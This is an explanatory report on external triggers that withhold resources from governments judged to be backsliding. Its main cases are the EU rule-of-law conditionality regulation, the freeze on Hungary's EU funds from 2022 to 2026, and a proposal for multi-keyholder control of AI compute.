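# EU rule-of-law conditionality and democracy scorecards as external triggers for withholding resources

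## What an external trigger is and what it is meant to catch

An external trigger is a rule that withholds something of value from a government when an outside body judges that the country's rule of law or democracy has failed. Two such rules, both concerning money, have run long enough for people to study their results. Since 2021 the European Union has been able to withhold budget funds from a member state whose rule-of-law breaches endanger that budget, and it used this power against Hungary from 2022 to 2026. The Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC), a US aid agency founded in 2004, uses a published scorecard to help choose partner countries and can drop a country whose governance gets worse.

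A newer proposal applies the idea to artificial intelligence. The people who hold the cryptographic keys to large AI data centres would have to refuse a government's orders once an outside assessor found a serious decline in that country's democracy. The assessor might be Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project in Gothenburg that scores countries from experts' answers.

### Why lawful orders are the problem

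Soldiers, civil servants and contractors generally have to carry out lawful orders and may refuse unlawful ones. This rule works fairly well against a coup, because the plotters have no authority to command anyone, but much less well against an elected government that changes the law first. Once parliament has passed the statute and a minister with the proper powers has signed the order, domestic law may give the official who receives it no grounds to refuse.

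The legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele, in *Autocratic Legalism* (2018), described how governments do this. She took the term from Javier Corrales, who had applied it to Hugo Chávez's rule in Venezuela. She uses it to mean that an elected leader uses an electoral mandate and legal and constitutional change to remove the checks on executive power. Legalism in this sense requires only that lawmakers follow the procedure for making law, while constitutionalism also requires that the law's content respect rights and limits on power. A leader can therefore follow every lawmaking procedure while removing the constitution's limits on power. Researchers have since tested the theory's assumptions in Brazil, India and South Africa, a project that de Sa e Silva introduced in *Autocratic Legalism 2.0*.

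Hungary is Scheppele's main case. In 2010 Viktor Orbán's governing alliance won 68 percent of the seats in parliament with 53 percent of the vote, and a single two-thirds vote was enough to amend the constitution. One of its early laws lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, so a clerk who processed the retirements was applying a statute. The law removed some 200 judges, about a tenth of the total, as EUbusiness reported in *EU court blasts Hungary over forced retirement of judges*. But because the most senior judges ran the courts, their retirement opened up nearly half of the lower-court presidencies, according to Scheppele.

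Domestic warnings did not disappear at once. Hungary's own Constitutional Court annulled the judges' retirement provisions in July 2012, retroactively to 1 January, as the Hungarian Government noted in *EU court rules Hungary retirement law for judges discriminatory*. In November, the Court of Justice of the European Union condemned the same measure as age discrimination at work (*Commission v Hungary*, 2012). So an official in 2012 could point to a domestic ruling, but only months after the law took effect. Scheppele reckons that the government took three years to capture the Constitutional Court. The claim that officials have no domestic signal is therefore strongest for the later stages, when that court answers to the governing party.

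Outsiders also find the pattern hard to interpret. Orbán in Hungary and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in Turkey both added judges to their constitutional courts while giving those courts many more cases to hear, and critics could not tell whether this was court packing or extra resources. Leaders can also point to respectable models abroad. The United States tolerates gerrymandering, and Germany lets the size of electoral districts deviate from the average by up to 15 percent, but each country has other rules that limit the damage. Scheppele argues that a leader who copies both without those other rules can steal an election. An assessor who compares each reform separately with practice elsewhere may approve them all.

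A power grab may also lack the familiar signs of dictatorship. Scheppele argued in *Rights into Structures* (2025) that today's legalistic autocrats consolidate power by attacking checks and balances rather than by mass human-rights violations. A trigger that depends on mass arrests could therefore fail to fire during a power grab, which is called a miss. In her earlier essay, she put the time from the first such reforms to the end of any democratic pretence at a bit more than a decade.

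A trigger that goes off early has its own drawback, because some countries pull back before a power grab is complete. Ecuador's president Rafael Correa had a new constitution written to his liking, but when his attempt to extend his term failed, he accepted the result and let an election go ahead. If a trigger had gone off when he rewrote the constitution, some would call it a false alarm, meaning a trigger that goes off without a power grab, and others would say it had caught a real attempt. A drafter has to decide whether the rule is meant to catch attempts or only completed power grabs before anyone can measure how well it performs.

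### Rule of law, democracy and conditionality

Under Article 2 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU, Euratom) 2020/2092* (2020), usually called the conditionality regulation, the rule of law covers:

- legality, which implies a transparent, accountable, democratic and pluralistic way of making law;
- legal certainty;
- a ban on arbitrary use of executive power;
- effective protection by independent and impartial courts, including for fundamental rights;
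- separation of powers;
- non-discrimination and equality before the law.

This is a broad definition. Others use the phrase to mean only that a government acts through known rules which courts enforce. Scheppele wrote in *The Rule of Law Writ Large* (2025) that the rule of law "has become all things to all people". If a drafter leaves the phrase undefined, whoever applies the rule has to settle the main dispute.

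Scheppele briefly defines democracy as a political system in which leaders are accountable to the people. She adds that for this to last beyond one election, a country needs things like pluralistic media, neutral election officials, independent judges and an opposition that the government accepts as legitimate.

The EU's legislators wrote in the preamble to the regulation that neither democracy nor the rule of law can exist without the other. This is nearly true by definition, because they had already included so much democracy in their definition of the rule of law. On narrower definitions, a country can have either one without the other. An elected majority can strip the courts of power and still win a real election, while Hong Kong under British rule had independent courts and a governor appointed by London. This matters in practice to a drafter because a test of judicial independence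 and a test of electoral democracy can give different results for the same country in the same year.

Conditionality means making money or another benefit depend on stated conduct by the recipient. Much of it concerns ordinary matters such as accounts and audits. In an external trigger, the condition is an outside judgement about how a government holds and uses power. That judgement may take the form of a reasoned report or rest on a democracy index, which uses a published method to sum up how democratic a country is as a number or category. A rule that uses an index also needs a threshold, the score or change in score at which the trigger takes effect.

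### Five choices in every trigger

Anyone who drafts an external trigger has to decide who assesses the government, what test the assessor applies, who decides to act, what the rule withholds and how the government gets it back. The EU column below follows the regulation, and the MCC column follows *Millennium Challenge Corporation* (2026), a briefing by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress. Some cells in the last column are still open.

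| Choice | EU budget | MCC aid | Proposed AI compute rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | The European Commission | Outside organisations that supply the indicators | An outside assessor such as V-Dem |
| What test | A rule-of-law breach that harms the EU budget, or seriously risks harming it, in a sufficiently direct way | At least 11 of 22 indicators, plus two "hard hurdles" that a country must clear whatever its other results | Open: perhaps a set fall in a democracy score |
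| Who decides | The Council, where member governments vote | MCC's board | The keyholders, under a duty to follow the assessment |
| What the rule withholds | Payments, commitments and loans from the EU budget | Grants, generally of $100 million to $700 million over five years | Approval to use AI compute |
| How the government gets it back | Reforms, a fresh Commission assessment and a Council decision | Selection in a later annual round | Open |

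The EU and the MCC both place a political body between the assessment and the consequence. The Commission must make what the regulation's preamble calls a "thorough qualitative assessment", drawing on court judgments, audit reports and the opinions of expert bodies. Member governments then decide. At the MCC, a failing scorecard is enough to exclude a new applicant, but a passing one does not guarantee a grant, and the board decides whether to suspend or terminate a programme already under way. Five of the board's nine seats belong to government officials. Since 2025 the board has also considered whether a country offers opportunities to advance "America First" priorities. The Congressional Research Service points out that this criterion has no basis in statute and no public method of assessment.

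That discretion lets politics influence the decision, but it also lets someone correct a mistaken assessment before it does damage. A compute rule that obliges keyholders to follow an assessor's finding would remove most of that discretion, so the outcome would depend far more on the assessor and the threshold than it does under either existing scheme.

### What withholding is for

Withholding can protect the resource itself, induce the government to reform, or deny the government the means to do harm. Drafters often want one rule to serve all three purposes, but the purposes require different rules.

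The stated purpose of the EU regulation is to protect the resource, and its first article concerns "the protection of the Union budget". A breach must therefore bear on EU money. In principle, a government could take over its country's television stations without triggering the regulation, as long as the takeover did not affect the EU budget. The same purpose explains why a government whose EU payments are suspended must normally still pay the students, farmers or firms that a programme is meant to support.

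The MCC's scorecard is partly meant to encourage reform. The agency has long maintained that making decisions openly and basing them on data shows countries how to compete for its money. Such a rule can succeed without withholding anything if governments improve in order to qualify. For that to happen, they need a target they can realistically reach and a believable promise that the money will follow.

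The AI compute proposal aims at denial. It would succeed if a government could not run the AI systems it wanted to use against its own citizens, whether or not it changed its mind.

In October 2026 the Council ended its measures against Hungary and released €4.2 billion, after a new government under Péter Magyar had adopted anti-corruption reforms, as Euronews reported in *EU ends anti-corruption funding curbs on Hungary, freeing €4.2bn* (2026). The suspension had served its protective purpose, because the authorities that the Commission distrusted could not spend that money while it lasted. It is much harder to argue that the suspension induced the reforms, because a different government adopted them.

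A trigger meant to encourage reform also needs different rules from one meant to deny a government a resource. EU measures must be proportionate, and money is easy to divide, so the Council can suspend part of a programme. Withholding half of a country's AI compute, however, might still leave enough for a surveillance system. If the aim is reform, a government needs a clear and fairly quick way to regain the resource, but if the aim is denial, returning it early could let the government finish what it started. A mistaken suspension of funds delays roads and grants, and the EU can pay later, whereas a mistaken refusal of compute might leave a legitimate government without systems it needs that week.

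### AI compute and approval by several keyholders

AI compute is the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run large AI models. A government that wants to watch or coerce a population has always needed many people to carry out its instructions, and some of them may refuse. If AI systems can do that work, the people a power grab still depends on include those who control the compute.

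Compute is also easier to withhold than the other ingredients of AI. People can easily copy data, algorithms and finished models, but chips are physical objects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that this makes compute detectable, measurable and "excludable", meaning that users can be kept from using it. A handful of firms also dominate several steps in making the chips. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), the largest data centres draw too much power and cover too much ground to hide, though newer methods make it more feasible to spread a large training run across scattered hardware. Sastry and colleagues also point out that a trained model can run on much less hardware than its training took. Refusing access to a large data centre therefore does not stop a copy that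 already runs elsewhere.

Whoever controls the chips can deny others access to compute. This power can be used against a government, but a government that controls the chips can also use it against everyone else. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that the same properties that give the state and large firms leverage through compute also make it hard to share. One response is to divide control among several keyholders.

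In an *m*-of-*n* scheme, *n* people or bodies each hold a key, and an action goes ahead when any *m* of them approve. The internet's naming system uses such a scheme for the master key that authenticates its top level. To use that key, staff need three of the seven smart-cards issued for the device that holds it, according to *Key Ceremony Roles* by IANA, which runs the procedure. *Signing the root in public* (APNIC, 2025), a keyholder's account, explains that such a quorum prevents anyone from acting alone and lets the work continue if somebody is missing.

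For a refusal rule the important number is how many keyholders have to say no. If *m* approvals are enough, a refusal holds only when at least *n* − *m* + 1 keyholders take part in it. With seven keyholders:

| Approvals needed (*m*) | Refusals needed to block | Absences the scheme can tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 |

The internet's three-of-seven arrangement favours continuity. It would be a weak barrier to a government, since officials would need to persuade, replace or threaten only three people. Requiring all seven keyholders would give each of them a veto, so a single illness or private grudge could stop the machines.

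Sastry and colleagues discussed the all-must-sign version as a way to stop dangerous training runs, and compared it with nuclear weapon locks that take more than one authorised person to open. They called the idea speculative, perhaps justified only in extreme scenarios, and warned that it could give enormous power to each veto holder. They suggested government regulators among the possible keyholders. The proposal here uses the same mechanism against the government. Keyholders would check whether an assessor has found against the government giving the order, instead of whether a particular computation is safe.

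Keyholders could refuse by not signing. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design in which small security circuits throughout a chip let it work only if they have recently received a licence, so withholding licences is enough to stop it. Such a lock might not hold against a state. Cloud companies already sell hardware checks that prove what a chip is running, but according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a substantial though narrowing gap separates these checks from ones that could resist a nation-state with physical access to the chips. A government could get that access by sending police into a data centre on its own territory.

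## How the EU regulation turns a breach into a suspension of funds

Article 4 of the European Union's conditionality regulation requires a Commission official to show that there has been a breach of the rule of law and that the breach affects the EU budget or seriously risks affecting it. The second is harder to show because the link to the budget must be "sufficiently direct".

### What the official has to prove

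Article 3 gives examples of a breach by a government: endangering the independence of judges, leaving unlawful decisions by public authorities uncorrected, withholding staff and money from those authorities, and failing to carry out court judgments.

The breach must also concern at least one of eight matters listed in Article 4. Seven relate to the handling of EU money: the offices that award contracts and grants, the auditors, the prosecutors who pursue fraud, the courts that review what these bodies do, the penalties for fraud, the recovery of misspent funds, and cooperation with the EU's anti-fraud office and public prosecutor. The eighth covers any other conduct that is relevant to the management of the budget.

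Suppose a government dismisses a group of prosecutors for political reasons. The official has a case if they handled fraud in EU-funded road contracts. A dismissal of prosecutors who handled police violence may be just as grave, but the item on prosecutors does not cover it, because prosecution services count only so far as they deal with offences against the EU's finances. The Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed this limit in its *Judgment of the Court (Full Court)* (2022) on Hungary's challenge to the regulation. A law that weakens every court at once is easier to bring under the regulation, since those courts also review EU spending, but the official must still show how it affects the EU budget.

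The Court accepted that the Commission may act before money has gone missing, based on effects it can reasonably foresee, if those effects are highly probable and have a "genuine link" to the breach. In its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026), the Commission takes this requirement to exclude any link that is hypothetical, too uncertain or too vague.

### From notification to vote

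The procedure in Article 6 lets the government reply twice. In its first reply, it may offer remedial measures, which are reforms intended to stop the EU from withholding money.

| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Written notification of the facts and grounds | Commission | None |
| Observations and any offer of remedial measures | Member state | 1 to 3 months, as the Commission decides |
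| Assessment of the reply | Commission | 1 month, as a guide only |
| Comments on the planned measures, especially their proportionality | Member state | 1 month |
| Proposal to the Council, if the remedies are inadequate | Commission | 1 month |
| Decision | Council | 1 month, or up to 3 in exceptional circumstances |

If both sides use all the time allowed, the procedure takes five to nine months from notification. The only case so far, against Hungary, ran from April to December 2022, according to the case note *Case C-156/21, Hung. v. Eur. Parl. & Council*.

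The Council decides by qualified majority, which normally means at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Article 6 does not remove the accused government's vote. The same majority can amend the Commission's proposal. In Hungary's case, the Council cut the proposed suspension from 65 to 55 percent of the funds concerned, as the Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank, noted in *Raising the cost of rule of law breaches* (2026).

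The procedure has no deadline for starting. The Commission must send a notification once it finds reasonable grounds, unless it considers that another EU procedure would protect the budget more effectively. This exception gives it wide discretion. In a resolution of December 2025, the European Parliament regretted that the Commission was treating the regulation as a last resort, and asked it to explain its decisions not to act. The Commission replied that the regulation does not require it to publish assessments that find no grounds for action, and that doing so would be a disproportionate burden. Outsiders therefore cannot count the breaches that the Commission examined but did not act on, so they cannot calculate how often the regulation fails to trigger action when a breach occurs.

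### What the Council can withhold

The available measures depend on who manages the money. Where the Commission pays a public authority directly, the Council can suspend payments, forbid new commitments (the budget's legal promises of money for a given year) or demand early repayment of loans. The Commission and the member state jointly manage most regional funding, and national authorities pay the firms, universities and local councils that carry out the projects. For this funding, the Council can suspend the approval of a programme, suspend or reduce commitments, cut advance payments, or suspend payments.

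Under the Court's strict reading of proportionality, the size of a measure must match the breach's effect on the budget, and the breach's gravity or duration counts only as a guide to that effect. A severe attack on the courts that puts little EU money at risk can therefore justify only a small suspension. Measures should target the affected programmes as far as possible. The Council may target other programmes only when it cannot adequately target the affected ones and has no other way to protect the budget as a whole.

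It is less clear how to get from these principles to a figure such as 55 percent. Parliament has asked the Commission to publish a step-by-step method for calculating proportionality. The Commission has replied that it will revise its guidelines once it has enough cases to learn from.

Article 5 also requires the government to keep paying the people and firms that a suspended programme supports. For jointly managed funds, the government must report on its compliance to the Commission every three months. An unpaid recipient can complain through a Commission website, but must attach proof of having first filed a formal complaint with the national authority.

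Hungary objected that having to keep paying recipients would force it to finance EU programmes from its own budget and might push it over the EU's deficit limits. The Court replied that the obligation to pay already existed under other rules, and that a government cannot use its deficit to escape the conditions attached to EU money. The national treasury is therefore supposed to bear the cost. If the government does not pay, the Commission can recover money or reduce its support for the programme, but it has no legal basis to take over jointly managed funds and pay the recipients itself.

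### How a government gets the money back

A government can adopt new remedial measures at any time and send the Commission evidence that the conditions of Article 4 no longer hold. The Commission then normally has one month to respond. Even if the government sends nothing, the Commission must reassess the case within a year of the Council's decision. It may propose that the Council lift the measures, or adapt them if the government has solved part of the problem, or it may give written reasons for leaving them in place.

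The Council needs the same qualified majority to lift a suspension as to impose one, so inaction, which previously kept the money flowing, now keeps it frozen. Funds are released only if the Commission proposes it and enough governments agree. The work of gathering evidence also shifts from the Commission, which had to establish the original case, to the affected government, which has to show that it has fixed the problem.

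Under Article 7 of the regulation, suspended commitments for year *n* cannot return to the budget after year *n* + 2, so a government must secure the release of its suspended 2022 commitments by the end of 2024 or lose them. This deadline gives the government a reason to act quickly, but once it has passed, no reform can recover that year's money, so the lost sum is no longer an incentive to reform.

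The Court has made clear that the Council must lift the measures when the breach no longer affects the budget, even if the breach continues. A government could in principle get its money back by building honest controls around EU funds while keeping its hold on the rest of the state. This is logical for a rule that protects a budget, but it would be a serious gap in a rule meant to stop a power grab.

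### Why the test is so narrow

The Commission's first draft, from 2018, was broader. It addressed financial loss caused by "generalised deficiencies as regards the rule of law", a phrase that would have let an assessor consider the condition of a country's institutions as a whole. The legislators also considered a reverse majority vote, under which a Commission proposal takes effect unless a qualified majority rejects it. The final articles contain neither the phrase nor the voting rule.

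Part of the reason was that the EU treaties already had a procedure for countries that abandon the Union's values, in Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union (not Article 7 of the regulation). It covers democracy and human rights as well as the rule of law, requires no connection to money, and can suspend a government's vote in the Council. But before any sanction, the European Council, made up of the heads of state and government, must unanimously find a serious and persistent breach. Only the accused country is excluded from the vote, so two governments that protect each other can block sanctions. Article 7 has never led to sanctions, as the Centre for European Reform, a think tank, noted in *Can the EU's next budget defend democracy and the rule of law?* (2026).

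Hungary and Poland argued in court that the regulation was an unlawful way round the Article 7 procedure. The Court agreed that legislators may not set up a parallel procedure with essentially the same subject, aim and measures as Article 7. But it upheld the regulation because its aim is to protect the budget and because the Commission can examine only breaches with budgetary implications. The narrow test satisfied reluctant governments, and without it the Court might have annulled the regulation.

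### The compromise of December 2020

Hungary and Poland could not block the regulation, which needed only a qualified majority. In November 2020 they instead vetoed the EU's seven-year budget and the financing of its pandemic recovery fund, both of which required unanimity. The European Council (2020) ended the stand-off in December by adopting conclusions on how the Commission would apply the regulation.

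According to these conclusions, the mechanism requires a direct and "duly established" causal link between a breach and the EU's finances, so the "mere finding" of a breach is not enough. The list of triggering factors is closed, and the regulation "does not relate to generalised deficiencies". The Commission would hold a thorough dialogue with a government before formally opening a case. It would also propose no measures until it had finalised its guidelines and, if anyone challenged the regulation, the Court had ruled.

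This agreement can be read as sabotage of the regulation. The treaties give the European Council no legislative role, yet its members agreed that the Commission would not apply the regulation while two of the governments most likely to face it challenged it in court. Hungary filed its case in March 2021, the Court ruled in February 2022, and the Commission adopted its guidelines that March. The Commission sent the first notification in April 2022, almost sixteen months after the regulation began to apply and a few weeks after Viktor Orbán won another election. Renew Europe (2025), the liberal group in the European Parliament, still argues that the Commission should have acted "from day one".

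The conclusions can also be read as harmless, since they did not change the regulation's text. The regulation already contained much of what they say, including the direct link, proportionality and the preference for other procedures where these work better. On several disputed points, the Court later reached much the same position from the regulation's own text. It required a genuine link and treated the list in Article 4 as closed despite the catch-all clause. The Commission also says it spent the waiting period screening reports and court rulings for possible breaches.

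The harmless reading is mostly right about the substance, except on generalised deficiencies. The regulation's preamble treats widespread or recurrent breaches as especially dangerous to the budget, so an official who took the line on generalised deficiencies too literally would ignore some of the best evidence. The critics have the better case on timing, because screening documents does not suspend any money, and the governments under threat had obtained more than a year's delay without amending the law.

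Another concession appears only in the preamble, which allows an accused government to ask for a discussion in the European Council. No decision is supposed to follow until that discussion has taken place, normally within three months of the Commission's proposal. But the Court pointed out that a preamble has no binding force and that Article 6 gives the European Council no role. A drafter who wants to allow such a delay, or rule it out, should do so in the operative text.

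### What the Court required of outside reports

On 16 February 2022 the Court dismissed both challenges in full, Hungary's in case C-156/21 and Poland's in case C-157/21, *Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022). Paragraphs 280 to 288 of the Hungarian judgment are the most useful part for anyone who wants to tie a trigger to an outside assessment.

Hungary complained that the regulation lets the Commission use "relevant information from available sources" without defining which sources or how to weigh them. It argued that the Commission might rely on people whose objectivity had not been established, or on non-binding recommendations. The Court answered that the regulation gives the sources no "specific or absolute probative value" and attaches no "specific legal effects" to them. A critical report is therefore only evidence, whoever publishes it, and the Commission remains responsible for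 checking that it is relevant and reliable.

When it opens the procedure, and periodically afterwards, the Commission must tell the government which information it intends to rely on. The government may challenge the value of each item. If the Council then adopts measures, the government can go to the EU courts, which may review the merits of the Commission's assessment.

The preamble names several expert bodies, including the Venice Commission, a group of constitutional lawyers attached to the Council of Europe. It also lists the European Commission's annual Rule of Law Report and the EU Justice Scoreboard, a set of comparative statistics on national courts that is the closest item on the list to an index. Like the other sources, the scoreboard has no automatic effect. The European Commission repeated this point in 2026, writing that such documents "do not provide self-standing evidence".

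If the Commission wanted to rely on a fall in a country's V-Dem score, it might be able to use the score as evidence, because the regulation's list of sources is not exhaustive. V-Dem would first have to count as a recognised institution, or at least as a reliable source. The Court also noted that the regulation refers to decisions, conclusions and recommendations rather than opinions, and a government would surely argue that a score built from experts' answers is a collection of opinions. A Commission official would have to defend the method and respond to the government's objections.

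A government can respond to an audit report because the auditors describe particular contracts, which it can dispute one at a time. A drop of a few hundredths in a democracy score is much harder to dispute. Unless someone can explain which events changed the answers of the experts who rate the country, the government has little to rebut and the Commission has little to check.

Under the Court's reading of the regulation, a score could not suspend funds by itself. The ruling interprets one EU law and does not forbid index-based triggers elsewhere, but Hungary's objection would arise under any of them. Someone has to be responsible for the quality of the assessment and hear the government's side. If keyholders must follow a published score, nobody has that job unless the drafter assigns it.

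One option is to let a fall in the score open a case, as the Commission's notification does, and have a body that examines the underlying events make the decision. But a procedure with hearings, like the EU's, takes months, and a government that knows it may be refused compute can use that time to find it elsewhere.

### Proposals for the 2028–2034 budget

The EU has also withheld money over the rule of law through two other tools, introduced at about the same time as the regulation. One is a condition in the Common Provisions Regulation, which governs regional and some other funds. The other is the set of reform "milestones" in the Recovery and Resilience Facility, the EU's pandemic recovery fund. The Jacques Delors Centre and the Centre for European Reform both compare these tools, and the differences between them explain much of the argument over the next budget.

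| Tool | What sets it off | Who decides | If no decision comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 7 of the EU Treaty | Serious and persistent breach of any EU value | European Council unanimously, without the accused country, then the Council | The country keeps its rights |
| Conditionality regulation | Rule-of-law breach with a direct link to the budget | Council, on a Commission proposal | Money flows |
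| Common Provisions Regulation | No effective respect for the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights in spending the funds | Commission | At the start of a programme, spending goes unreimbursed |
| Recovery and Resilience Facility | Unmet reform milestones | Council approves the plan, Commission assesses the milestones | Money stays in Brussels |

At the peak, the conditionality regulation accounted for less than a fifth of the money frozen for Hungary. The Commission found it easier to act where it could decide alone, or where a government had to meet conditions before each payment.

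In July 2025 the Commission proposed adding to these rules in the 2028–2034 budget. Each country would draw up a national and regional partnership plan for most of its EU funding. Together the plans would account for €865 billion, almost half the budget (Euronews, 2025). The existing regulation would stay in force, and the plans would be subject to two further conditions, respect for the Charter and respect for the rule of law. The Commission could suspend payments by itself for breaches of the Charter but would need a Council decision for breaches of the rule of law. In either case the government would have two months to offer remedies. In rule-of-law cases the Council would then have four weeks to adopt, amend or reject the proposal. As under the recovery fund, governments would also have to put reforms into their plans and complete them to be paid.

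Commission president Ursula von der Leyen called the approach "smart conditionality". Its main novelty is that if a government failed to remedy a breach within a year, the EU would permanently cancel the affected funds and could move them to programmes that national governments do not run, especially ones that support democracy, civil society or the fight against corruption. Parliament and the Council would decide on each transfer in the annual budget. Governments would also have to show in advance how they would keep paying recipients during a suspension.

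This would help with a weakness of the present regulation, which can suspend a country's funds without helping the people whose rights are at stake. But it would also let a government tell its voters that Brussels had taken money for their roads and given it to the government's critics. Members of the Renew group instead proposed a "Rule of Law Restoration Fund" that would set frozen money aside (Agence Europe, *Renew Europe MEPs propose 'Rule of Law Restoration Fund'*).

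Other members of the European Parliament (MEPs) object to the whole design. The legal journal eucrim described a letter in which MEPs asked the Commission to enforce the existing regulation properly instead of adding overlapping instruments. They wanted breaches to lead automatically to the loss of funds, with no reshuffling of suspended money. Parliament mainly worries that reshuffling would let a government make up its losses from another EU programme, which is different from sending the money to programmes the government does not control.

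In its December 2025 resolution, which grew out of its *Report on the implementation of the rule of law conditionality regime* (2025), the European Parliament also asked for a role in decisions. It wanted closer ties between funding and the Commission's annual Rule of Law Report, as eucrim noted in *EP Calls for Improvements to Conditionality Regulation*. The Commission has partly done this by making the annual report one of the reference documents for the new plans. Renew Europe would go further and freeze funds "the moment a government backslides". A final decision is unlikely to come that fast if the government must first see the evidence and answer it.

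The Jacques Delors Centre welcomes most of the proposal but thinks it keeps the weakest part of the old system, the vote in the Council. A qualified majority against Hungary was already hard to reach, and one against France would be much harder, both politically and because France's larger population gives it more weight in the vote. The centre wants to revive the reverse majority that the legislators rejected for the present regulation. It also objects to a clause that gives the rule-of-law condition priority when a breach falls under both conditions, because the clause sends cases to the Council that the Commission could otherwise settle alone.

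The Jacques Delors Centre and the Commission disagree about what the new rule-of-law condition would require. The centre reads it as dropping the direct link to the budget, which it calls a potential game changer. The Commission maintains that both conditions still imply a link between the breach and the budget. If the centre is right, the EU would gain a much broader trigger, but a future government could make a version of Hungary's old argument that a condition on money is really a punishment that belongs under Article 7.

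The final wording depends on a negotiation much like the one in 2020, because the seven-year budget again needs every government's consent. Leaders scheduled a special summit for 26 and 27 November 2026 and hoped for a deal in December, according to the Fondation Robert Schuman's *Cadre financier pluriannuel 2028-2034*. Any government that expects to face the new conditions can still ask for softer ones in return for its vote.

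## The freeze on Hungary's EU funds, 2021 to 2026

On 15 December 2022 the Council suspended about €6.3 billion of EU funds for Hungary under the conditionality regulation. It lifted the suspension on 13 October 2026. By then only about €4.2 billion was left to release, because Hungary had permanently lost the rest.

### From the first questions to the vote

The Commission first requested information, which the regulation allows before a formal notification. The dates below come from the Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2022/2506* (2022), which suspended the funds.

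| Date | Step | Days since the request |
|---|---|---|
| 24 November 2021 | Commission requests information | 0 |
| 27 January 2022 | Hungary answers | 64 |
| 27 April 2022 | Commission sends the notification | 154 |
| 27 June 2022 | Hungary sends its first reply | 215 |
| 20 July 2022 | Commission announces the measures it has in mind | 238 |
| 22 August 2022 | Hungary sends its second reply, with 17 remedial measures | 271 |
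| 18 September 2022 | Commission proposes a 65 percent suspension | 298 |
| 13 October 2022 | Council extends its own deadline by two months | 323 |
| 15 December 2022 | Council suspends 55 percent | 386 |

The suspension came 386 days after the first questions and 232 days after the notification. The regulation's time limits apply only after the notification. Hungary's first reply offered no adequate remedies. Hungary sent a list of reforms on 19 July, but this was only a day before the Commission's next letter and too late for the Commission to consider at that stage. In October Hungary asked for more time, and the Council agreed because the promised reforms were numerous and technical.

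The 386-day delay did little damage in this case because the EU had not yet approved the three spending programmes concerned, so it could suspend the money before Hungary received it. A government that already controls the resource, such as one with a data centre on its territory, could keep using it throughout the delay.

Only Hungary and the Polish government of the time voted against the suspension, according to the Hungarian news site Telex (*Hungary starts year with loss of more than €1 billion*, 2026).

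### What the Commission found, and what it left out

Most of the findings concerned public procurement, the process by which public bodies award contracts. Commission auditors had found irregular tenders in two successive budget periods. In the second, from 2014 to 2020, the EU imposed larger financial corrections on Hungary than on any other member state, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council implementing decision* (2022). A financial correction cancels or recovers EU money because of errors in how a country spent it.

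The Commission also paid for a study of more than 270,000 Hungarian public contracts from 2005 to 2021. The Corruption Research Center Budapest compared politically connected companies with unconnected ones. From 2005 to 2010, connected companies were 1.5 to 2.1 times as likely to win a contract. After 2011, they were 2.5 to 3 times as likely across all contracts, and 3.3 to 4.4 times as likely for contracts with EU money.

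Hungary disputed the data and the method. It also argued that its controls on EU money worked, because single-bidder tenders were rarer in EU-funded procurement than in nationally funded procurement. The study's figures count against this argument, because connected companies had a bigger advantage when EU money was involved. A higher success rate does not by itself prove favouritism, since connected companies may also be larger or more experienced. But the gap grew much wider after 2010, and differences in size or experience would have to explain that growth too.

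Hungary also argued that irregularities from before 1 January 2021, when the regulation began to apply, could not count. The Commission replied that they could if the same systemic breach was still going on. Anyone drafting a trigger can avoid this dispute by stating in the rule how far back an assessor may look.

The findings on conflicts of interest mainly concerned public interest trusts, the foundations that had taken over many of Hungary's universities. Politicians sat on their boards, and the Commission doubted that the rules on procurement and conflicts of interest applied to them. The Commission also objected that nobody could effectively challenge in court a prosecutor's decision to drop a corruption case. The prosecution service could also reassign such cases without giving reasons.

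The Commission had also asked Hungary about the independence of its judges, but the Council's decision contains no finding that the courts lacked independence, and no findings on elections, broadcasting or government by decree. The decision gives a detailed account of Hungarian tenders but little evidence about whether voters could still remove their government. The EU pursued some of these matters by other routes. *Hungary* (Wahl, 2026), a chronology for the legal journal eucrim, records a Court of Justice ruling in February 2026 that Hungary had infringed freedom of expression by refusing to renew the licence of the radio station Klubrádió. In the same month the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group, warned that "state of danger" rules still gave the executive excessive power.

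### The seventeen remedial measures

Hungary contested the findings but promised 17 reforms, which it said it would keep in force without time limit. Thirteen of them included steps due by 19 November 2022. The table groups all 17 and gives the Council's December 2022 view of them.

| Promised reform | Number of measures | The Council's view |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity Authority to oversee the use of EU funds | 1 | Serious weaknesses |
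| Anti-Corruption Task Force, with half its members from outside government | 1 | Commitment met |
| Anti-fraud strategies and wider asset declarations | 1 | Strategies adequate, loopholes in the declarations |
| Transparency of public interest trusts | 1 | Inadequate |
| Court review when prosecutors drop corruption cases | 1 | Serious weaknesses |
| Stronger audits and conflict-of-interest checks | 1 | Commitment met |
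| Fewer single-bid tenders, and a tool to count them | 3 | Early steps taken, one measure not yet due |
| Contract database and a way to measure procurement performance | 2 | Commitments met |
| Competition plan, training and cost support for small firms | 3 | Not yet due |
| Use of the EU's risk-scoring software, and cooperation with its anti-fraud office | 2 | Steps taken |
| Publication of public spending | 1 | Steps taken late, one gap left |

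Hungary formally set up the Integrity Authority on time. Parliament passed the law on 4 October, the board members were in post by 4 November, and the authority held its first official meeting on 18 November, a day before the deadline. Hungary had promised the authority wide powers, including the power to make public bodies suspend a tender.

The law did not make clear that the authority kept its powers over a project after Hungary withdrew it from EU financing, so a ministry might have escaped a check by switching to national money. The arrangements for going to court when a public body ignored the authority's recommendation were weak, and so was the procedure for dismissals. The authority also had no power to verify government ministers' asset declarations.

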